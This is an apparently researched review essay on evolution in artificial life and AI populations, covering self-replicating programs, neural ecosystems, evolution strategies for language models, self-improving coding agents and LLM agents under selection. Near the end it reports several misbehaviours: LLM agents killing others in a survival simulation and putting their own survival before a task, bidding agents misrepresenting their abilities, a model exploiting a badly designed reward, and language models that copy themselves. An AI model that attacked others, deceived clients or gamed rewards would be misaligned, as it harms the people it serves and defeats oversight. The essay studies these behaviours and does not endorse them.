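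It is also unclear how many attacks were predation in the ordinary sense. To benefit as a predator, an agent has to kill, walk to the victim's cell and eat the remains. The paper reports attacks and kills, but not how often attackers went on to eat their victims' remains. Killing could also benefit an agent by removing competitors for nearby food. A test like Yaeger's with the cannibals could help distinguish these explanations by preventing attackers from eating their victims' remains and checking whether the attacks continue.

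The researchers also chose how much damage an attack did. When they halved it, so that one attack no longer killed a fully healthy agent, attacks became rarer and killed fewer agents, and the population grew. Reducing the damage to a quarter of the original had little further effect.

These experiments are therefore evidence about how selection adjusts the use of an existing harmful ability, but not about how likely it is to produce a new one. Tierra provides better evidence for that, since none of its instructions was designed for parasitism and the parasites exploited a general rule about reading and running code. Restraint in Hamon and colleagues' world is also closer to a discovery than the attacks are. Their agents could only move or stay still, and some came to wait beside food although they had no built-in action for saving it.

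### Agents that can program robots

Agents can do much more in *JaxLife* (Lu, Beukman and colleagues, 2024), where they can send messages, alter the terrain and program robots. The robots do not reproduce or use energy, but they can move, change how much food a place produces and push agents around. As in the other recent systems, the simulator creates offspring by copying a parent's weights and adding noise. If every agent dies, it starts again with random networks.

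The robots can in principle carry out any computation. Lu and colleagues proved this by arranging a row of robots by hand to run a simple rule already known to be capable of universal computation, given unlimited space. The agents evolved much simpler uses for the robots.

In runs with 128 agents and 32 robots, the agents formed diagonal stripes of altered terrain and travelled along them, and robots on the same stripes helped make the ground more fertile. The largest of these structures later collapsed. Lu and colleagues describe the behaviour as rudimentary agriculture and tool use. They did not report runs without robots, which would show how much the agents depended on the robots.

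Lu and colleagues measured communication by how strongly an agent's action would change if the messages it received changed slightly. This sensitivity rose over time in most runs, but stayed near zero with 256 agents, the largest number they tried. The measure shows only that messages affected behaviour, not that they were useful, since a misleading message could affect an agent just as strongly. More agents brought both more structure and more instability. With 32 agents no clear patterns formed on the map, while 256 agents periodically exhausted their main food source. The researchers left open whether the agents' behaviour was altruistic or selfish.

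### Networks that write out their own code

A simulator copies the agents in all of these ecosystems, but neural networks can reproduce in other ways. In *Self-Replicating Neural Programs*, Schmidgall (2021) wrote a program that reads its own source code into memory, sets up a small network with random weights and trains it by gradient descent to output that code one character at a time. When the output is correct, the program saves it as a new file and runs it. The new program trains its own network from scratch.

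To let the programs evolve, Schmidgall had each one produce two offspring with random changes to a few settings, such as the number of neurons and the learning rate, which controls how far weights move at each training step. At most 16 programs could run at once, and when that limit was reached, the system shut down the oldest. Programs that trained faster reproduced sooner. Over 500 programs, the average time to produce a copy fell from 175 seconds to 41, and the learning rate rose from 0.001 to about 0.015.

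The program does not need the network to copy itself, because it already has its source code in memory and could save it directly. Schmidgall acknowledges this when he notes that computers can copy themselves trivially. A mutant that skipped the training would reproduce almost at once and soon displace the others. No such mutant could arise in his experiment because mutation changed only the settings, not the code. In Tierra, where mutation could change the copying code, shortcuts of this kind spread.

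The same researcher also evolved networks in the opposite way in *Evolutionary self-replication as a mechanism for producing artificial intelligence* (Schmidgall and Hays, 2021), where the simulator did the copying and agents only had to survive. The agents occupied a line of cells. Each played a game in its own cell and could leave a mutated copy in an empty cell next to it. When an agent died, a neighbour's copy could take its cell.

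These systems, together with those from earlier sections, cover every combination of representation and copying.

| | The replicator's own code performs the copying | Outside software performs the copying |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour lies in program instructions | Tierra, Avida | GenProg |
| Behaviour lies in a neural network | Schmidgall's neural programs | Schmidgall and Hays; Hamon and colleagues; Bejjani and colleagues; JaxLife |

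A result from Tierra might therefore fail to apply to AI either because AI models are neural networks or, separately, because they do not copy themselves. In Schmidgall's programs, each generation passes on code and settings but not the network's weights, which disappear with the program that trained them. Language models are close to the reverse, since developers copy the weights and keep the training code elsewhere.

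Schmidgall and Hays's experiments also show how much a designer can specify without a reward, because the rules for death and energy guided the agents' evolution much as a reward would. In one version of a boxing game, an agent died as soon as its opponent was ahead on points, and agents evolved to stay slightly ahead and let the clock run out. In another, a single punch was fatal, and agents evolved to stand in a corner and jab, which kept the opponent from throwing a punch. An agent playing Space Invaders, where clearing the screen ends the game, left one alien alive and dodged its shots. In a running task, agents gained energy only by moving forward.

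### How far the ecosystems resemble AI populations

The large ecosystems share three important features with modern AI: neural networks produce the behaviour, other agents affect the environment that supplies the networks' inputs, and outside software copies the weights. Unlike a Tierra parasite, an agent in Bejjani and colleagues' world can't gain an advantage by dropping its copying code, because it has none. It has to get resources more effectively than other agents, which is closer to how one AI agent might compete with another.

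The first agents in these ecosystems have random weights, and Walsman told John that mutation is the only way an agent changes. The agents have never encountered anything made by humans. Language models, by contrast, have already learned from human writing before any developer compares them, and that writing contains many examples of bargaining, sharing, threats and lies. A small change to a language model could make one of these behaviours more common, whereas a population of random networks may need a long time just to evolve a way back to water. The ecosystems are therefore a poor guide to which behaviours would appear first among AI models, or how quickly.

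Another difference is that the simulated agents have a metabolism. An agent that finds no food dies and its weights are lost, whereas an AI model's weights survive the failure of any one instance. The closest equivalent to starvation would be an AI agent that had to earn the money for its own computing and stopped running when it ran out. If such agents could also pay for altered copies of themselves, the results on foraging and extinction would become more relevant. But Hamon and colleagues' agents gained nothing from food beyond what they needed, while an agent that could spend extra money on more copies would have much less reason to hold back.

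The findings about population size need particular care when applied to AI models. Every birth changes every weight, so nearly all of the 60,000 agents in the largest runs had slightly different networks, and thousands of variants could be tried out at once. Thousands of instances of a few AI models include only a few variants, which makes them a very small population by comparison. Public collections of fine-tuned models contain far more variants, but those models do not share an environment where a successful one can take over its neighbours' space.

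## Mutated weights and trained weights

The main reason to prefer evolved neural agents to self-replicating programs as a model of AI is that the agents' behaviour depends on the weights of a neural network, as a language model's does. But random mutation and selection set an evolved agent's weights, while gradient descent sets a language model's. Results from evolved agents would apply more readily to language models if both methods led to the same behaviour. Whether they do depends on what the optimised score measures and on the starting weights.

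### Two ways up the same slope

Suppose a network has only two weights, and its score is

R = 10 − (w₁ − 3)² − (w₂ − 1)².

The network currently has w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 2, so it scores 5. Gradient descent works out the slope from the formula. Here the slope is 4 for the first weight and −2 for the second, so the score rises if w₁ goes up and w₂ goes down. A step of 0.1 times the slope gives weights of 1.4 and 1.8 and a score of 6.8. (Developers usually lower an error, called the loss, instead of raising a score, which only reverses the sign.)

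Evolution strategies, a family of methods from the 1960s, can find the same slope without the formula. The modern version creates N mutants by adding a random perturbation ε, multiplied by a noise scale σ, to the current weights. It scores each mutant and then computes

slope estimate = (R₁ε₁ + R₂ε₂ + … + R_Nε_N) / (Nσ).

This is the average of the perturbations, each weighted by its mutant's score, divided by the noise scale. Four mutants are enough for the example:

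| Perturbation of (w₁, w₂) | Score when σ = 0.1 | Score when σ = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| (+1, +1) | 5.18 | −19 |
| (+1, −1) | 5.58 | −3 |
| (−1, +1) | 4.38 | −51 |
| (−1, −1) | 4.78 | −35 |

With σ = 0.1, the estimate for the first weight is (5.18 + 5.58 − 4.38 − 4.78) / (4 × 0.1) = 4. For the second it is (5.18 − 5.58 + 4.38 − 4.78) / (4 × 0.1) = −2. Both match the true slope. With σ = 4, every mutant scores far below the parent's 5, but the estimates are still 4 and −2 because the mutants that moved in good directions lost less than the others.

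Real perturbations are random and don't balance as neatly as these four, so the estimate is noisy. Researchers usually subtract the average score before weighting, which removes much of the noise. Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*, point out that, on average, the estimate equals the slope of a smoothed score, which is the mean score of the mutants around the current weights. The method therefore favours weights that still work after small random changes.

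The method discards all the mutants, so none has offspring, and adjusts the single parent's weights. The original version, from 1965, was closer to natural selection because it compared one parent with one offspring and kept the better of the two.

### When accepted mutations follow the gradient

Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020), in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, analysed a scheme much like the original one. It changes every weight of a network by a random amount with standard deviation σ. If the mutant's loss is no higher, the mutant replaces its parent. If the loss rises by ΔU, the mutant replaces its parent with probability e^(−βΔU), where a larger β makes the test stricter. For very small mutations, they proved that the weights change at each step by

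−(βσ²/2) × (slope of the loss) + random noise.

Apart from the noise, this is gradient descent with a learning rate of βσ²/2. If the scheme never accepts a higher loss, the network still moves downhill on average, but by about 0.4σ per step however steep the slope is.

Whitelam and colleagues checked this on a network with 7,489 weights that learned to reproduce a sine curve. The average of 100 independent runs was almost the same network that gradient descent produced, but individual runs were much more scattered. According to the theory, noise moves each weight by about 0.7σ per step, or about 61σ across all the weights, compared with 0.4σ of movement downhill. The downhill steps add up because they point in similar directions, while the random ones partly cancel.

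The proof assumes that each mutation is small enough for the loss to change almost linearly across it, that the loss is a fixed function of the network's own weights, and that the networks do not interact. When the researchers made the mutations much larger, the correspondence no longer held. More complicated kinds of neuroevolution, such as those that change a network's structure, do not correspond to simple gradient descent. There is no general threshold for a small mutation, so only a test could show whether those in Bejjani and colleagues' ecosystem, about 17% of a typical starting weight, are small enough.

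### Language models tuned by mutation

In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) used evolution strategies to tune every weight of seven language models with 0.5 to 8 billion weights each. They needed only 30 mutants per round, whereas earlier studies had used 10,000 or more for networks with at most a few million weights. Researchers had assumed for years that the method could not handle billions of weights.

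Their main task was Countdown, in which a model must combine given numbers into an expression that equals a target. They compared evolution strategies with PPO and GRPO, two forms of reinforcement learning. Both PPO and GRPO sample answers from a model, score them, and use gradients to make the better answers more likely.

| Model | Accuracy before tuning | PPO | GRPO (30 answers per question) | Evolution strategies |
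|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 0.5 billion | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.5% | 14.4% |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | 31.2% | 55.1% | 52.8% | 66.8% |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 0.4% | 11.2% | 13.0% | 16.8% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 8.1% | 42.8% | 51.3% | 61.2% |

Evolution strategies did best on all seven models, even though Qiu and colleagues tuned the reinforcement learning methods for each model and used the same settings for evolution strategies throughout. But Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) pointed out in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* that most of this evidence came from a single dataset.

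Later comparisons were closer. In *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026) tuned a four-billion-weight Qwen model on four tasks, again with 30 mutants per round. After 300 rounds, evolution strategies led GRPO by 1.5 to 5.2 percentage points. Ba and colleagues used 32 mutants and models of 1.5 to 7 billion weights, and found that GRPO gave larger average gains when a model had one attempt at each problem. Evolution strategies did better when a model had 16 or 32 attempts and needed only one correct answer. After training with GRPO on school mathematics problems, models did worse than before at both 16 and 32 attempts in 15 of 18 comparisons. According to Ba and colleagues, *Beyond the Best Guess* (Hayes, Meyerson and colleagues, 2026) found the same advantage for evolution strategies with repeated attempts.

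*Agentic ESOpt* (2026) describes using the method to tune agents of four and nine billion weights that fill in a Sudoku over several steps. An agent earned a reward only for a complete and legal solution, and the populations had just 8 or 16 mutants.

### Similar scores from very different weights

Hoy and colleagues found that the two methods reached similar accuracy by changing the weights in almost unrelated directions. Evolution strategies also moved the weights about 90 to 100 times as far as GRPO did. Most of that distance is a random walk. If the score ignored the weights completely, the expected squared distance after T rounds would be

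α²Td / N,

where α is the step size, d the number of weights and N the number of mutants per round. With α = 0.00075, T = 100, d = 4 billion and N = 30, this gives a distance of about 87. The measured distance after 100 rounds on Countdown was also 87. The weights of agents in the large ecosystems probably drift in the same way wherever they make no difference to reproduction.

Behaviour that the score does not measure can drift too. When Hoy and colleagues trained the model on their four tasks in sequence, its accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 77.5% to 73.8% with evolution strategies and rose to 78.3% with GRPO. Its score on a test of following instructions rose 2.2 points with evolution strategies and fell 1.3 points with GRPO. Abdi and colleagues had attributed such forgetting to large changes in the weights. Ba and colleagues disagree and think the earlier models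 had overfitted small training sets. In their experiments, a small subset of the larger weight changes accounted for the improvement on the task, and models mostly kept their other abilities under suitable settings.

In one experiment, the method also affected whether a model exploited a badly designed reward. Qiu and colleagues rewarded a model for short answers without checking that they were correct. GRPO sometimes produced strings of nonsense symbols unless the penalty for departing from the original model was strong enough. Evolution strategies did not, even without a penalty. The researchers suggest that exploits rarely survive small changes to the weights, so they do badly under a method that favours weights whose nearby mutants also score well. If so, evolution strategies would offer little protection against an exploit that many nearby mutants share. The experiment also tested only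 one reward on one model.

How a network reached its weights matters, even when two methods start from the same model and raise the same score. The resulting networks differ mainly in behaviour that the score doesn't measure, and many of the worries about AI systems concern such behaviour.

### Improvement without fitter offspring

A basic difference between evolution strategies and natural selection is that evolution strategies can improve a parent even when all its mutants do worse. In *The Evolution Strategies Paradox*, Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026) tuned a seven-billion-weight model on Sudoku and Countdown, with 30 mutants in each round. Early on, some mutants beat the parent. Later, all 30 usually did worse, but the parent kept improving, as it would with σ = 4 in the two-weight example.

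Smaller mutations produced some mutants that beat the parent, but the model then improved more slowly. Tiny changes to the weights make accuracy jump irregularly, and with small mutations these jumps hide the difference between good and bad directions. Dailey and colleagues also tried moving the parent a short way toward the best mutant alone. This worked, but not as well as averaging all 30.

A population in an ecosystem could not improve like this, because nobody averages the results from failed mutants and uses them to update a surviving network. The mutants are the next generation, so if every one were worse than its parent, the population would decline as the parents died. The success of evolution strategies on language models is therefore good evidence that random weight changes carry useful information, but weak evidence about what would happen if mutated language models reproduced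 on their own.

### A score that depends on rivals

Whitelam and colleagues' proof also requires a loss that depends only on a network's own weights. In an ecosystem, the number of offspring an agent leaves depends on its rivals as well. Suppose each agent spends a share a of its time driving others away from food, and the population average is ā. An agent's expected number of offspring is

2 + 3(a − ā) − a.

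An agent that raises its own share by 0.1 takes 0.3 offspring from its rivals and loses 0.1 through the effort, so the more aggressive variant always spreads. But when all agents have the same share, the middle term is zero and each leaves 2 − a offspring. Selection therefore moves the population from a = 0, where each agent leaves two offspring, to a = 1, where each leaves one.

Selection favours the variant with more offspring at every stage, and when mutations are small, each stage may still resemble a step of gradient descent. But the slope changes as the rivals change, so the population can end up with a lower score than it started with. Floreano and colleagues' deceptive robots, for example, ended up doing worse than robots without lights, although the points for food and poison never changed. Gradient descent on a fixed loss, with small enough steps, cannot end up worse than it started.

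The two cases differ in whether a model's score depends on the other models, not in whether mutation or gradients change the weights. If developers trained two models against each other by gradient descent, each model's score would also depend on the other's weights. But a mutant's accuracy on Countdown does not depend on how well the other 29 mutants play. Training on fixed problems is therefore a poor match for an ecosystem, even when it uses evolution strategies.

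### What pretraining puts within reach

Thirty mutants can improve a language model partly because the search starts with a model that developers have already pretrained on a huge amount of human text. In *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola (2026) made random changes to pretrained Qwen models with 0.5 to 32 billion weights and counted how many of the mutants improved on various tasks. The share that improved rose steadily with the size of the model. The mutants were mostly specialists that got better at some tasks and worse at others.

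Gan and Isola then tried a method without gradual improvement. They drew several thousand random mutants, kept the best 50 and chose each answer by a vote among them. With the same training computation, this method mostly matched or beat PPO, GRPO and evolution strategies. When they started from networks without pretraining, the results stayed near zero at every size.

In a smaller experiment that helps explain this, the researchers mutated a simple network for predicting the next value of a curve, then tested how the mutants continued a straight line. Without pretraining, mutations hardly changed the network's predictions. After pretraining on a mixture of waves, lines and other shapes, different mutants continued the line in different ways, some correctly. After pretraining on lines alone, the network was already right and mutation added nothing. The predictions that random mutation could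 produce depended on the variety of the pretraining data.

Some of the improvement in language models is shallow. On school mathematics problems, 50 mutants of a three-billion-weight model, voting on each answer, gained 19.0 percentage points by putting correct answers into the required format and 12.3 by solving problems that the original model got wrong. Gan and Isola suggest that mutants of a pretrained model might differ in personality as well as in skill, but their tests do not show how easily mutation could bring out a tendency to threaten or deceive.

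Agents in the large ecosystems have never learned from human text, and switching from mutation to gradient descent would not change that. Using mutation would not by itself rule out learning from text. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues, 2025), for example, applies evolution strategies to pretraining as well as to later tuning.

### What a shared substrate supports

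Some findings about weights should apply to both evolved agents and language models, because both are neural networks. Very different weights can produce similar behaviour, so two agents that forage equally well may respond differently to a situation that neither lineage has faced. Their success at foraging doesn't predict that response, just as accuracy on Countdown didn't predict a model's general knowledge.

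The fact that the robots and AI models both use neural networks is much weaker support for predicting what AI models will do to each other. Altruism evolved in Avida's programs, which have no neural networks, as well as in robots, so the robots' networks are not what makes that result informative about AI. Neural networks also don't explain the robots' misleading lights, because training a network on a fixed score without rivals would not have rewarded misleading signals.

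A closer experiment would fill an ecosystem with slightly different copies of a pretrained model and let them compete for the computing time they need to run and reproduce. Mutation would then act on behaviour learned from human text, and each variant's success would depend on the others.

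## Language-model agents under selection

Experiments with language-model agents come closer than the simulated ecosystems to a population of competing AI systems, but they seldom change the models' weights. In most of them, every agent runs on the same fixed model. The agents vary in the text they pass to their offspring, which is either the program code around the model or the instructions in its prompt. The many agents that a company runs on one model often vary in the same way.

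A language-model agent may be selfish or cooperative for three reasons. Its model may have learned the behaviour in training, its prompt and situation may bring the behaviour out, or selection may have favoured it over several generations. Unlike the foraging robots, which started with random weights, a language model can share, threaten or deceive in the first generation. Researchers therefore have to rule out training and situation before they can attribute the behaviour to selection.

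### Coding agents that rewrite their own code

The Darwin Gödel Machine is named after Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change will help. Such proofs are impossible in practice, so *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaces them with tests. Each individual is a coding agent made up of a fixed language model and Python code that evolves and determines the agent's tools, prompts and working routine.

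The system starts with one simple agent and builds an archive of agents. To make a new agent, it picks a parent from the archive, and a second language model reads the log of a task the parent failed and proposes one general improvement. The parent then makes that change to its own code. If the resulting agent runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive. In the main run, 51.3% of new agents could still edit code.

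The archive never removes a working agent, so benchmark scores mainly affect how often an agent becomes a parent. The chance is proportional to

weight = 1 / (1 + e^(−10 × (score − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + n),

where n is the number of working children the agent already has. An agent that solves 50% of its tasks and has no children has a weight of 0.5, about ten times that of a childless agent that solves 20%. Once the better agent has nine working children, its weight is 0.05, almost the same as the weaker agent's 0.047. Avida has no such discount for success.

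After the system had produced 80 new agents, the best one solved 50.0% of the tasks on SWE-bench, a set of real problems from Python projects, compared with 20.0% for the first agent. On Polyglot, which has exercises in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The experiments date from 2025 and used models that are now old, so the gains are more informative than the scores themselves. Zhang and colleagues also removed parts of the system to see which ones mattered. In these tests, the Polyglot scores come from a sample of 50 tasks, of which the first agent solved 14.0%.

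| Version of the system | SWE-bench | Polyglot sample |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Best agent is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| First agent writes all the changes | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Latest working agent is always the parent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

In the last version, every change was still an attempt at improvement, but there was no choice among parents, and the agents gained at most three points. Directed changes therefore did little here without selection among the results. However, a single line of descent also cannot go back after a bad change, which may explain part of the difference.

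The agents reproduce much as Avida programs do. An agent that can no longer edit code leaves no descendants, like an Avida program that can no longer copy itself, and the other agents' scores on tasks the researchers chose affect how often they reproduce. Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent scored lower than their own parents. Similarly, a harmful mutation came right before EQU evolved in the Avida lineage that Lenski and colleagues traced. Some of the drop in the agents' scores may be noise, since a score of 20 to 40% on 60 tasks has a standard error of five or six percentage points. The comparison is also limited because the archive keeps a weak agent for the whole run, while an Avida program with a harmful mutation has to reproduce before another program's offspring replaces it.

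Mutations in Avida are random copying errors, while here a language model reads about a failure and writes a remedy. That model also saw the hidden tests for the failed task, so a new agent could in principle have scored higher by storing answers. Zhang and colleagues checked the logs and code changes by hand and found no sign of this.

The evolved code did not always help other models much. When the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet replaced the original model on SWE-bench, it scored 19.0% with the first agent's code and 59.5% with the evolved code. The code that evolved on Polyglot with OpenAI's o3-mini raised the scores of two Claude models by only 1.2 and 1.3 points. Zhang and colleagues cite both results as evidence that the improvements carry over between models, but the Polyglot gains are too small to support this. An agent's code seems to adapt partly to its model, so a developer who changes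 the model may lose some of the gains from selection.

Later systems let more of the process evolve. *Hyperagents* (2026) lets an agent edit the procedure that generates changes. This brings the system closer to Tierra, where mutations could alter the copying code. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes another successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which judges an agent by its whole line of descendants as well as its own performance.

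These results are not evidence about selfish traits, because a coding agent's benchmark score does not depend on what the other agents do. The experiment is more like a company choosing among versions of a product, although writers on AI disagree about whether selecting agents by benchmark score counts as breeding.

### Language models as the source of mutations in Core War

Steen Rasmussen's early attempt to evolve Core War programs failed partly because random mutation broke so many of them. In *Digital Red Queen*, Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) instead used a language model, GPT-4.1 mini, to mutate the programs, which are called warriors. The model receives a short manual for the game's machine language and an existing warrior, and tries to improve the warrior. A neural network writes the variants, but selection acts on lists of instructions, as in Tierra and Avida.

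The fitness score is explicit. In a battle of N warriors that lasts T steps, the warriors still alive at each step share N/T points equally. If two warriors both survive to the end, each scores 1. If one destroys the other halfway through, it scores 1.5 and the loser scores 0.5. Warriors can copy themselves around the memory as a tactic, but this copying does not produce the next generation. An outside program picks each parent at random from a stored collection, and the score affects only which warriors stay in the collection.

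To preserve variety, the researchers sorted warriors by how much memory they used and how many processes they started, and a new warrior could replace only a lower-scoring one of the same type. Without this rule, evolution produced weaker warriors. Poor performers sometimes led to good ones, as in the archive of coding agents.

Kumar and colleagues first evolved a separate warrior against each of 294 human-written opponents. Together, these specialists beat or tied 96.3% of the opponents, but the average specialist beat or tied only 27.9%. Warriors that the language model wrote without evolution beat an average of 1.7% of them. The model's training alone was therefore of little use in this unusual language, and most of the improvement came from repeated selection.

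In the main experiment, each round evolved a new warrior against the winners of earlier rounds. Over 96 runs with different starting warriors, the winners did increasingly well against human-written programs they had not faced before. Their results also became more alike across runs, although their code did not. Hoy and colleagues found a similar pattern in language models whose accuracy was nearly the same despite very different changes to their weights. Selection may therefore make behaviour easier to predict than the code behind it. But the convergence was weak, and Kumar and colleagues could detect it only by combining many runs.

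The warriors' aggression is to be expected, because they score by outliving their opponents. The arms race is one-sided because earlier winners never change, whereas Tierra's hosts and parasites adapted to each other. Kumar and colleagues suggest populations that adapt to each other as a next step.

### Language models that produce their own offspring

In both of those systems, language models write changes to something else. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (Hintze, 2026) studies language models that themselves reproduce. A model that copies its weight file exactly produces no variation for selection to act on, so Hintze looked for ways of reproducing that introduce errors.

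His main design starts with a program of 1,791 characters, which he calls the genome. When it runs, it builds a small language model with about 1.2 million weights and trains it to output the genome. The surrounding software then has the trained model generate text one character at a time, and uses that text as the offspring's genome. The model sometimes outputs a wrong character, which is a mutation. Unlike Schmidgall's neural programs, these replicators can reproduce only through the network's output.

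Hintze followed one lineage for three generations and drew 20 offspring from each model. Between 14 and 15 of each 20 were exact copies. The rest could not reproduce, usually because a single wrong word broke the program. When he added a long comment that the computer ignores, a mutation in the comment passed to all 20 of the mutant's offspring. A neural network makes mutation gentler only if offspring inherit its weights. These offspring inherited code, so they were as fragile as self-replicating programs even though each one trained a network.

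In larger tests, selection improved these replicators. It also favoured more accurate copying, because most mutations were harmful. Unlike an organism, a language model can copy itself perfectly, and Hintze points out that this may eventually stop its evolution. He also tried using the weights as the genome, but those populations broke down, stopped changing, or adapted slightly and then stalled.

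Five of the nine leading commercial and other flagship models he tested could write a working genome of the first kind. But these tiny replicators do little except reproduce. A useful language model would need much more computing to pass on its abilities by training a new model. With a model of 0.6 billion weights, this training took billions of words or word fragments and days of computing, and the new model still acquired only part of its parent's abilities. For now, a capable model would need the least computing to spread by exact copying, which supplies no variation.

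### Donations across ten generations

Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, studied whether agents would keep giving to strangers. Each of 12 agents started with 10 units of a resource. In each round, the agents met in pairs, and one agent in each pair could give the other any amount of its resource. The recipient received twice that amount. No two agents met more than once in a game, so a donor could not expect the recipient to repay it. Before deciding, a donor saw how much the recipient had given in its last turn as donor, along with a short history of the gifts that led up to it.

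The agents would finish 12 rounds with an average of 30,720 units each if every donor gave everything, and with their original 10 if nobody gave anything. An agent could do better by keeping its resources while others gave, unless later donors noticed and gave it less. The foraging robots had no memory, so they could not cooperate through reputation.

The six agents with the most resources survived to the next generation. Six new agents then received the survivors' strategies and scores and were instructed to modify this advice into their own strategies, so each new agent could inherit from six parents. The process ran for ten generations, and every agent in a run used the same language model.

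Donations rose on average over the generations in populations of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, changed little in Gemini 1.5 Flash and fell in GPT-4o. In the examples Vallinder and Hughes print, a first-generation Claude agent opened by giving 40% of its resources and a tenth-generation one gave 62%, while the corresponding GPT-4o agents gave 20% and 6%. Cooperation failed to develop in two of the five Claude runs, where the average first-generation donation was 44% and 47%, compared with 50 to 54% in the other three. Vallinder and Hughes suggest that cooperation may depend on a threshold of initial generosity, though five runs are too few to locate one.

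Another version of the experiment let a donor spend some of its resources to take away twice as much from the recipient. Claude's average resources rose, Gemini's fell substantially and GPT-4o's hardly changed. Gemini agents punished in 14.29% of encounters, which destroyed resources on both sides. Claude agents punished in only 0.06%, a handful of encounters across all five runs. So few punishments can hardly have taken much from free riders. If the option helped Claude, it probably worked as a threat, but the runs varied so much that chance could also explain the gain.

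It is unclear how much of the change came from selection. In six generations of the best Claude run, but only two of the best GPT-4o run, the survivors had been more generous than the agents that dropped out. This difference corresponds to the covariance term in the Price equation. But new Claude agents were also often more generous than the survivors they learned from, while new GPT-4o agents were often less generous. This corresponds to the transmission term, which could raise or lower donations even if survival were random. Vallinder and Hughes acknowledge that they did not rule out a bias in transmission. The agents also knew that the richest half would survive, so they could plan for selection.

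*The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (2025) describes a similar problem in its simulations. When agents follow simple rules, high-earning strategies spread because other agents copy them. With language models, the norms that emerge also depend on the models' existing biases and the wording of the prompts.

### A market with a control group

The obvious remedy is to run the same population with random survival, as Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) did in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* with agents that solved arithmetic problems. Each run had 20 agents, all using Claude Sonnet 4.6 but with different instructions. Each agent started with 1,000 units of money and earned 100 for each answer. When an agent went bankrupt, a new one replaced it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the new agent's instructions by revising those of one of the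 five most profitable survivors.

In one market, agents paid a fine of 500 units for each wrong answer. In the other, wrong answers were free, but agents paid 1 unit for each token of output (a word or part of a word). A third group had no money or bankruptcy, and the researchers replaced two randomly chosen agents in each round. No agent knew the payment rules, received feedback or remembered earlier rounds, so none could adjust its behaviour to the market.

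| Condition | Accuracy, round 1 to round 25 | Tokens per answer, round 1 to round 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Fine for wrong answers | 37% to 94% | 312 to 443 |
| Charge for tokens | 37% to 10% | 309 to 160 |
| Random replacement | 38% to 67% | 310 to 383 |

Selection pressure was about equal in the two markets at the start. In the first market, which had a fine for wrong answers, an agent with 37% accuracy lost an average of 215 units a round (100 − 0.63 × 500 = −215). In the second, which had a charge for tokens, an agent that used 309 tokens a round lost 209 units each time and went bankrupt in the fifth round. An agent in the first market needed 80% accuracy to break even, and the average agent had passed that level by the end. Breaking even in the second market required using no more than 100 tokens a round. The final populations still used more than that, so they were losing money and remained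 under pressure to write less.

In the control, where survival was random, accuracy still rose by 29 percentage points, about half of the 57-point rise in the first market with a fine. The 29-point rise was not statistically significant over ten runs, but it suggests that the language model tended to rewrite instructions in ways that produced longer and more accurate work. Selection raised accuracy further, since final accuracy was significantly higher with the fine than without it. Without the control, selection would have appeared to cause the whole increase. In the token market, selection worked against this rewriting bias, so the bias cannot explain the fall there.

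Accuracy also collapsed in the token market, although wrong answers carried no penalty. Claude solves these problems more accurately when it writes out its working, so instructions that shortened the working also produced more errors. Across all 1,751 agents, the correlation between accuracy and token use was 0.82. A buyer who chose only the cheapest agents could get careless ones without intending to.

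Pilgrim and colleagues, who did not study selfish behaviour, contrast their design with a 2026 study by Ying and others, in which agents bidding for contracts came to misrepresent their abilities and won more work. Those agents reflected on their results and rewrote their own instructions, which is closer to individual learning than to selection among variants. The study therefore does not show that deception would spread through a population whose members could not adapt in this way.

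### Plenty and scarcity in a simulated world

In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025), Masumori and Ikegami placed language-model agents in a world based on Sugarscape, a simulation of individuals gathering food on a grid. An agent used 1 unit of energy to stay still and 2 to move, and gained 50 from each food source. It could share energy, kill another agent and take its energy, or use 150 units to produce an offspring. The prompt described these actions and the risk of death but contained no instruction to survive.

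When food was plentiful, the population of GPT-4o-mini agents grew exponentially over 200 steps. Masumori and Ikegami had disabled sharing and attacking in that experiment, so it did not test how agents treated each other. In longer runs with both actions available and a limit of 60 agents, GPT-4o agents shared often and occasionally attacked, while GPT-4.1-mini agents shared little and often tried to reproduce.

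To test extreme scarcity, the researchers put two agents next to each other with 20 units of energy each and no food. GPT-4o agents attacked in 83.3% of trials, and agents using two Gemini models attacked in 50%. The other five models never attacked. Claude 3.5 Haiku shared energy in 83.3% of trials. The percentages and averages are consistent with six trials per model, which would make 83.3% five out of six.

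An attack in this test could delay death but could not lead to reproduction, because two agents had at most 40 units between them and an offspring required 150. Natural selection in that world would therefore not have directly favored killing for those units, at least while no food arrived. The GPT-4o agents already had the tendency to attack when the test began.

Adding a sentence that told the agent it was a player in a simulation game reduced GPT-4o's attack rate from 83.3% to 16.7%. Masumori and Ikegami take this as a sign that the original attacks reflected a real survival instinct. The model may instead have continued the kind of story that each prompt suggested. With six trials for each prompt, chance alone would produce a difference this large about 8% of the time. The added sentence made no difference to Gemini 2.5 Pro, which attacked in half of the trials either way.

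A second test is also ambiguous. The prompt told agents to fetch treasure, and GPT-4o agents always obeyed when there was a safe path. When the only route crossed poison that the prompt described as deadly, they obeyed in a third of trials. In the other trials, they may have put survival before the task, or they may have judged the task impossible because they expected to die before reaching the treasure. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro obeyed every time.

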